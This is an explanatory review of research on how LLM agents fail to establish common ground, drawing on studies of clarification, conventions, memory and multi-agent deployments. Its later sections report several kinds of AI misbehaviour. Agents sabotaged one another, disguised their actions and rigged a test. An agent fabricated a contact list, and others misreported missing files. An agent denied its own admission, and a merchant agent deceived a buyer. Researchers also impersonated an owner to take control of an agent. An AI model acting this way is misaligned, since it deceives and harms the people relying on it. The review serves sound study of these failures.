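An agent that has read every message may still misunderstand one. The usual remedy is to ask for clarification, but early chat models rarely did. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on recorded conversations in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a charity donation. At each of that person's turns, the model was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message. On average, it used clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see" 77.5 percent less often than people did. In the emotional support and donation conversations, it never asked for clarification.

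Training may be part of the problem. Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In one such collection, 18 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14 percent of the preferred ones. The longer Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on these pairs, the less the timing of its questions and acknowledgements matched people's. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more didn't solve the problem. In emotional support conversations, the share of its messages with follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for people. It asked few clarifying questions, and their timing matched people's worse than chance.

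In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification in 6 percent of their turns, and the models did so in 2 percent of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

These ratios compare models with their users, not with people in the assistant's role. In a separate set of conversations, people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 percent of their turns. But they had less need to, because their users corrected them in 3 percent of turns, compared with 18 percent for the models. The models also acknowledged requests more often than people did, which Shaikh and colleagues think gives a false sense of understanding.

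The Rifts benchmark has 1,740 opening requests from real users, some of which call for a question before an answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent accuracy, with 96 percent on requests that needed no question and 2 percent on those that did. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54 percent with the help of a second model that predicted when the user would run into trouble. This comparison favours the method, because the researchers had used the same kind of predictor to select the requests.

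Developers can also reward a model for asking questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards both the timing and content of those questions. The trained model's success rate was 80 percent higher than the original's and about 5 percent higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. But unlike the bottle order, many requests in Rifts are visibly incomplete, such as "I need to remove a heart".

### Questions in a group

A good suggestion can also fail because the listeners change it. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies an agent that joins a group discussion and prompts its members to reconsider their assumptions. In one task, the group sees the cards D, A, 4 and 7 and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is A and 7, since the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

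The longer version of the paper, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), describes how the agent's help could go wrong. The agent suggests turning over an odd number but doesn't tell the group to leave the 4 alone. Another member adds the 7 to the existing plan, and the group turns over A, 7 and 4.

Common training methods for a single user assume that a message takes effect as written. Let π(a′|s) be the probability that the agent sends message a′ in situation s, and c(a|s, a′) the probability that its partners treat a′ as a. The group acts on message a with probability Σ π(a′|s)c(a|s, a′), summed over all messages a′. Nath and colleagues prove that, because training ignores c, the resulting agent is optimal only if its partners don't modify its messages.

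A method that loses its guarantee doesn't necessarily perform worse. Nath and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in six ways and placed each version in groups of GPT-4o agents. On the coarser of two accuracy measures in the card task, instructing the GPT-4o agents to modify the suggestions lowered accuracy for two of the five standard methods and raised it for the other three. FAAF, which the same researchers had helped design for such discussions, did best on this measure in both conditions, with 48.5 and 52.6 percent. The experiment supports training for groups, but it doesn't show that reinterpretation usually harms agents trained for one user.

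A second task, working out the weights of coloured blocks, showed that more common ground isn't always better. With ordinary partners, groups helped by an agent trained with DPO, a standard method, ended with slightly more common ground than those helped by the FAAF agent, but the DPO groups had an error rate of 16.6 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for the FAAF groups.

### Training models to use short labels

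In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua and colleagues used 2,000 television scripts to teach Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to settle on short labels, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students did with "the ice skater". A program found things that a script first described at length and later mentioned more briefly. The models learned to prefer the short expression for later mentions and the long one for first mentions, so that they wouldn't use a label before their partner could know what it meant.

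In the test, each model described one of four everyday items without naming it, and GPT-4o mini had to pick out the item. Over six rounds, Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26 percent, from 42 to 31 characters, and Llama's shrank by 14 percent. Both models were slightly less accurate than their untrained versions at first, but their accuracy improved as their descriptions got shorter, and it ended close to that of the untrained versions. People's descriptions shrank to 17 characters, not counting about a third of the participants, whom the researchers excluded for inconsistent wording.

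These models learned by imitation. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, instead trained Gemma 3 12B on how well its own descriptions worked. The model wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model guessed the picture from each. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over longer or failed ones. With human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41 percent shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15 percent.

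Both parts of this reward were necessary. A model rewarded only for success made its messages 7 percent longer over the game. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, the accuracy of a GPT-5 mini listener dropped almost to chance.

The speaker and listener in these games saw the same pictures, and the speaker could see each guess before describing the picture again. The water firms' agents would get no feedback like this until someone counted the bottles. Training them to be brief could make them say "case" more often without making its meaning clearer.

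### Keeping a record of common ground

Agents also have to remember what a label referred to. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 questions about recorded conversations. In some conversations, two players explore rooms until they find each other, and in the rest, two people compare slightly different pictures. Each question identifies something by its relation to something else. One might ask for the colour of the sofa in the TV room when several rooms have sofas. People answered 87.5 percent of the questions correctly in a validation study.

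The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, averaged over four question types, with another model judging the answers. The structured record lists each object with its properties, its relations to other objects and who mentioned it.

| What the model used | Exploring rooms | Comparing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| Summary | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| Excerpts found by keyword search | 21.0% | 4.5% |
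| Structured record | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| Full conversation, with examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| Full conversation, after reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Structured record, after training the model to write it | 21.0% | 12.0% |

For the reinforcement learning, a program generated imaginary rooms and a language model wrote conversations about them, so the right answers were known in advance. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 18.5 points, but putting examples in the prompt worked almost as well.

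Training meant to improve the model's records made them worse. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could be rewarded for a poor record if a later step happened to get the answer right, or go unrewarded for a good one if a later step failed. When the model could choose its own format for the record, accuracy fell to about 4 percent.

The structured record did badly on the pictures because it often merged the two people's pictures into one, which erased the differences they were trying to find. A record for the water firms would need separate entries for the buyer's case and the supplier's case until the agents established that the two cases were the same size.

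### Agreements in long-term memory

An agent may remember a proposal but forget whether anyone accepted it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user agrees, and in another the user moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

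Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios of this kind into histories of 18 conversations. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash with four memory systems, and gave credit only if an agent acted correctly in both versions. No combination of model and memory system scored above 23 percent. With the full history available, the models scored only 3 to 14 percent.

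Qwen with the memory system Mem0 scored 13 percent but carried out only 26 percent of the ignored proposals. Most of its failures must therefore have been something other than unauthorised actions, such as asking again about something the user had already accepted.

The memory systems failed at different stages. LangMem lost the relevant information when writing its memory in 46 percent of its errors, and A-Mem failed to retrieve it in 55 percent of its errors. When models had the full history, the evidence was available in 71 percent of errors. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, showed how a proposal can turn into an instruction. When they kept an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time.

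A ledger recorded who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applied and which messages showed this. Software checked the ledger before the agent did anything consequential. With the full history, this raised scores from 6 to 56 percent for DeepSeek and from 13 to 49 percent for Qwen.

Acceptance is often less clear in real chats than in these scenarios. In one collection of real chats, users accepted 41 percent of assistants' proposals only implicitly and didn't respond to 24 percent. The agents behaved similarly in both situations. Even a perfect ledger wouldn't show whether the two firms in the bottle order meant the same thing by "case". It would correctly record that both had accepted "100 cases at $30" either way.

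### Conversation as joint action

İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, argue for building this kind of record into agents from the start. In their view, too many agents plan privately and use language only to give instructions and report results. They want agents to treat conversation as a joint action in which the partners form the plan together. Asking a question would be one of the planner's actions, chosen when its uncertainty about the partner's intent passed a threshold. A shared record, kept separate from the agents' private beliefs, would contain only what one agent had presented and the other had accepted.

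In their opening example, two agents in different time zones schedule a meeting. One writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and the other replies "Confirmed". Recording what they accepted wouldn't help, because the record would contain only "2 PM". The uncertainty threshold wouldn't help either if each agent was sure that the other used the same time zone.

İnan and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and experiments by others show that conversation and confirmation aren't enough to ensure shared understanding. One of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's robots confirmed that its partner had moved a kettle that didn't exist. Zeng and colleagues' pairs of GPT-5.2 agents could exchange unlimited messages about the baskets, but became less accurate with each round. These failures are compatible with the joint-action view, which requires repair as well as acknowledgement. But an agent that treats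 any "confirmed" as evidence of understanding could follow the proposed procedure and still order the wrong thing.

### Questions that can reveal a difference

The answer to a good check would be different if the two agents meant different things. The table shows how an honest supplier's agent would answer four questions about the bottle order.

| Question from the buyer's agent | If a case holds 24 | If a case holds 12 |
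|---|---|---|
| "100 cases, correct?" | Yes | Yes |
| "$3,000 in total?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Are we using the standard case?" | Yes | Yes |
| "How many bottles in total?" | 2,400 | 1,200 |

Only the last question can reveal the misunderstanding. It is also safer than "2,400 bottles, correct?", because a model that tends to agree might say yes without doing the calculation. The buyer's agent should work out its own answer before reading the reply. Otherwise it might adopt the supplier's number, much as a Grok 3 agent in the maze trusted its partner over its own map.

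*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a standard measure to such choices. A question's information gain is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. If the buyer's agent thinks 12 and 24 bottles per case are equally likely, asking for the total number of bottles gains one bit, while asking "100 cases, correct?" gains nothing. If the agent is 99 percent sure of 24, asking for the total gains only about 0.08 bits, and if it is certain, asking gains nothing. An agent that relied on this measure alone would skip the question when it was confidently wrong.

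The agent should therefore also consider what a mistake would cost. Suppose a shortage of 1,200 bottles would cost the buyer $500. A 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $5, which is probably far more than a short message costs. An agent that assigns zero probability to a mistake still needs a fixed rule, such as requiring every order to state the total number of items.

Asking for the number of bottles won't reveal every misunderstanding. If "the blue one" means still water to the buyer and sparkling water to the supplier, both could answer 2,400. Asking for the item number would expose the difference, provided both firms use the same numbering. If the agents agree on 10 percent below list price but have different list prices, asking for the total would show that the supplier means $3,150 and the buyer expects $2,880.

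## Records of miscoordination among working agents

Researchers built most of the tasks described so far to test one thing at a time. Logs from firms that use agents could show how agents misunderstand each other in ordinary work, but few firms publish any. The available records range from benchmark runs to a market in real goods, and the accounts of everyday commercial use are the shortest.

### Benchmark runs

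Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Their classification, MAST, has 14 types of failure. Agents did not ask for clarification in 6.80 percent of the failures they labelled, ignored another agent's input in 1.90 percent, and withheld information in 0.85 percent.

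The three types closest to a breakdown in common ground therefore make up less than a tenth of the total, but the smaller shares are uncertain. Three human annotators labelled 15 traces with an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o1 labelled the full set, and its agreement with human labels was 0.77. If a type makes up under 1 percent of the labels, many of those labels could be mistakes.

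The traces also come from benchmark tasks rather than customers' work. The agents in each team worked towards the same result, so they had no reason to hide anything from each other and probably had little to hide.

An annotator would have trouble classifying the bottle order. It looks like a failure to ask for clarification, because the buyer's agent never asked how many bottles a case held, but it also looks like withholding, because the supplier's agent never mentioned the number. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar symptoms can have different root causes, but here one cause would fit both labels.

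### Agents with separate files and separate employers

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 runs in a setting closer to business between firms. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had files that the others couldn't see. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6. The researchers could compare what an agent told its partners with a record of what it had done.

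In one legal task, the lead agent had to write a memo about market shares. It listed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet as "not provided", although two other agents had them and the lead had contacted neither agent. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1. In another run, the lead reported that it had never received the text of a zoning ordinance. The only other agent in that run had the text, and the memo scored 0.91.

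These leads lacked facts, but they knew which ones and could look up whom to ask. Whether a lead contacted the others depended mostly on whether its task named the documents they held. Shekkizhar and colleagues add that an outsider couldn't tell a false "not provided" from deliberate deception without the logs from the agents' machines.

In a simulated security incident, the agents' messages alone made a conflict of goals look like a mix-up between two similar names. The lead agent said it had isolated a machine called "vpn-gw-1". An analyst agent replied that its evidence pointed to "vpn-gw-2" and asked the lead to isolate that one instead. The lead refused because the researchers had given it a cover-up role.

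The analyst's final report described the right machine in its text but entered the wrong one in the field "contained_host". Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as a case where the analyst noticed an error and failed to act on it. But "contained_host" could also mean the machine that the lead had actually isolated, in which case the analyst filled in the field correctly.

Agents sometimes checked their agreements well. Before filing a cloud-computing contract, a buyer's agent built on Claude wrote out the start and end dates, the monthly commitment of $7,900 and a discount of 12 percent off "rate card v2026.2". It asked the seller's agent to say so if its own copy differed. In the bottle order, naming the version of the price list would also have revealed that the buyer's price was outdated.

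But Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent in any of the runs that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. They relied partly on automated tagging, so they may have missed some cases.

### Many agents sharing one codebase

Anthropic reported in August 2026 on swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed edit that somebody had to merge into the main version.

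With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged only a small share. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games the agents made were bad.

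Every agent in a swarm ran on the same model, so different training can't explain the conflicts. The merge counts don't show what caused them. Two agents might have understood the division of work differently, not read each other's posts, or agreed on everything and still edited the same lines. The success of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is also hard to interpret, because agents that avoid shared files have less need to understand each other.

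### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic modelled another test on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the backend of the same software service in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

All the models soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to a resolution.

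All three agents knew which program they were fighting over, but their instructions conflicted, and none knew at first that the others had conflicting orders. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked this out, apologised in written messages and asked for a human to step in.

The 98 percent includes some Mythos runs in which one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done, so it doesn't measure restraint. A truce also couldn't make the three assignments compatible. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent had privately looked for a neutral-sounding test that its own language would probably win.

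### Who someone is and what they agreed

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as case studies. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, the cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

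In logs from 8 February, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. A researcher had asked another agent, Ash, to compare notes with Flux on Discord. When Flux saw its own messages in the channel, it began posting its source code so that it and the supposed copy could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't intervene, and Flux resolved the confusion itself after about six minutes. This was a failure of reference, because "the other Flux" didn't refer to anyone.

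Two days later, a researcher changed their Discord name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed the trick because the account's ID number hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash relied on the name and let the researcher take control. Ash took "Chris" to mean its owner in both channels, but in the new one it didn't connect the account with the person it had already caught.

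Doug and Mira faced a similar question on 3 February, when a researcher posing as their owner, Andy, emailed them that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the person using that account, who replied that he was still Andy. An impostor would have said so too, so the answer was as uninformative as a "yes" to "100 cases, correct?". Each agent also treated the other's agreement as a second check, although both were relying on the same account.

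On the same day, the two agents discussed a researcher who had asked each of them to move a file. Doug had refused and Mira had complied. Doug argued that the request was a trick, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry for this policy in Mira's memory files. The chat log records their agreement, but nobody knows whether Mira would still have refused such a request a week later.

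Their best collaboration began on 2 February, when Doug explained to Mira how to download research papers, apparently assuming that both had the same set-up. But Mira had no web browser, and the file it downloaded was far too small to be a paper. Mira told Doug what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. The agents ran on the same model, so only their machines and experience differed. They could fix the problem because the failed download was obvious at once, unlike a case that holds 12 bottles instead of 24.

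### A list that never existed

AI Digest, a research initiative, runs the AI Village, where agents from several developers work together on open-ended goals. The agents use real websites, share a group chat and keep memory files. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight.

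In 2025, four of these agents were organising a public event. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named after the list. All four agents then spent four days searching for the list, while people repeatedly told them it had never existed. AI Digest's timeline has an entry about the search at 18:47 on day 63 of the project. By then, o3 had reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist.

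The agents seem to have agreed on what they were looking for, but their shared belief was false, as it was for the household robots with the kettle. The belief began with a fabrication by o3, and Sonnet's empty file may have made the list seem more real. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes AI Digest's own verdict that "sycophantic agreement spread the false belief to every agent" and wasted more than eight hours.

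The agents' memory probably helped the mistake persist. Kozobarich explains that Village agents regularly summarize their work in notes for their next session, and that these notes can keep a conclusion but omit the doubts about it. In what may be the same incident, agents took the humans' correction as gaslighting. In a later history, an Opus 4.5 agent praised them for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

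### A comment on the wrong blog

*The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a failure of reference in the Village. At 10:46 one morning, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had replied to a reader's comment. The comment was on Opus's blog, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which set out to answer the same comment, searched all four posts on its own blog and didn't find it. At 10:54, Sonnet announced that it had discovered a "false completion", because the comment didn't seem to exist.

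Sonnet looked for the right comment in the wrong place, then treated a true report as false. After the search for the mailing list, an agent might understandably suspect another of making something up. Asking "On whose blog?" would have settled the matter in one message.

### A confession and a denial

In another Village project, the agents built a role-playing game, and each secretly rolled a die every day. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the code without the others noticing. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a routine progress update that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Opus 4.6 produced the logs with the time of the message. Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

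Some of the other agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had first spotted it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in a correct record.

Sonnet may have been lying, since the rules rewarded saboteurs for staying hidden, or it may have confused its memory with the chat, as it accused the others of doing. Its denial would read the same either way, so the chat log isn't enough to tell which happened. The other agents had the evidence but let Sonnet's confident denial outweigh it.

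### Real goods and commercial software

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were carried out, every agent ran on Opus 4.5. The agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

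One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The buyer's and seller's agents presumably meant the same snowboard, but the buyer's agent didn't know its owner already had one. Owners had told Claude what they wanted in interviews that lasted less than ten minutes. In another negotiation, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up a story about having just moved into a new home, and the outing still went ahead.

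Anthropic doesn't report how many deals involved the agents misunderstanding each other about goods or terms. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, but a deal can be rated fair even if the two agents had different terms in mind. The market was also an easy test of whether agents refer to the same things. Many of the goods were single objects that somebody could carry into the office, and one seller's listing specified "Exactly 19" ping-pong balls, giving the item count that "100 cases" leaves out.

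Goryachev retells a case closer to the bottle problem, from Anthropic's June 2025 account of its own research tool, in which a lead agent divides research among subagents. Given an instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent might study the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others separately study 2025 supply chains. The instruction fits both periods, just as "the blue one" fitted two products. But the two subagents that chose 2025 agreed on the period and still duplicated work, because nobody had divided it between them.

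The most damaging kind of failure is the least explained. Welty's *When your agents start breaking each other's code* describes two agents that independently changed the same file in Authexis, a commercial product. One of them created database locks that crashed the live system. The agents may have misunderstood their assignments or may have had no way to reserve a file, and the collision would look the same either way.

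### Finding the cause in a log

In several of these records an agent reports that something is missing or unavailable, and the reason is different each time.

| What the agent couldn't find | What had happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's comment | It was on another agent's blog | Reference |
| A list of 93 contacts | An agent had invented it | Fabrication |
| An expert's report | Another agent had it and nobody had asked | Missing facts |
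| Eight tents in stock | The merchant had 40 and hid them | Conflicting goals |

The tent example comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues. A shopper's agent noticed that a public shipping notice contradicted the merchant's claim that it had to wait 18 days for the factory to restock. The agent challenged the claim, but gave up when the merchant insisted that it had only two tents left, both on display. The shopper's log gives good reason for suspicion, but only the merchant's stock record shows that the tents were in stock. In the other three rows too, someone had to look beyond the agent's own messages to find the cause.

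People can misread these logs too. Before the episode with the second Flux, the agents' owner saw Flux and another agent replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and shut Flux down. Shapira and colleagues later found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

The surest way to identify a cause is to repeat the episode with one thing changed. Paliskara and colleagues traced some failed food orders to unread messages by repeating the same episodes with a rule that made agents read their messages first. Nobody can repeat a day in the AI Village, but a firm that had saved its agents' instructions and records could replay a negotiation. For the bottle order, it could change the supplier's record from 12 bottles a case to 24 and replay the conversation several times to allow for random variation in wording. If the messages stayed the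 same, the agents had never exchanged evidence about the size of a case.
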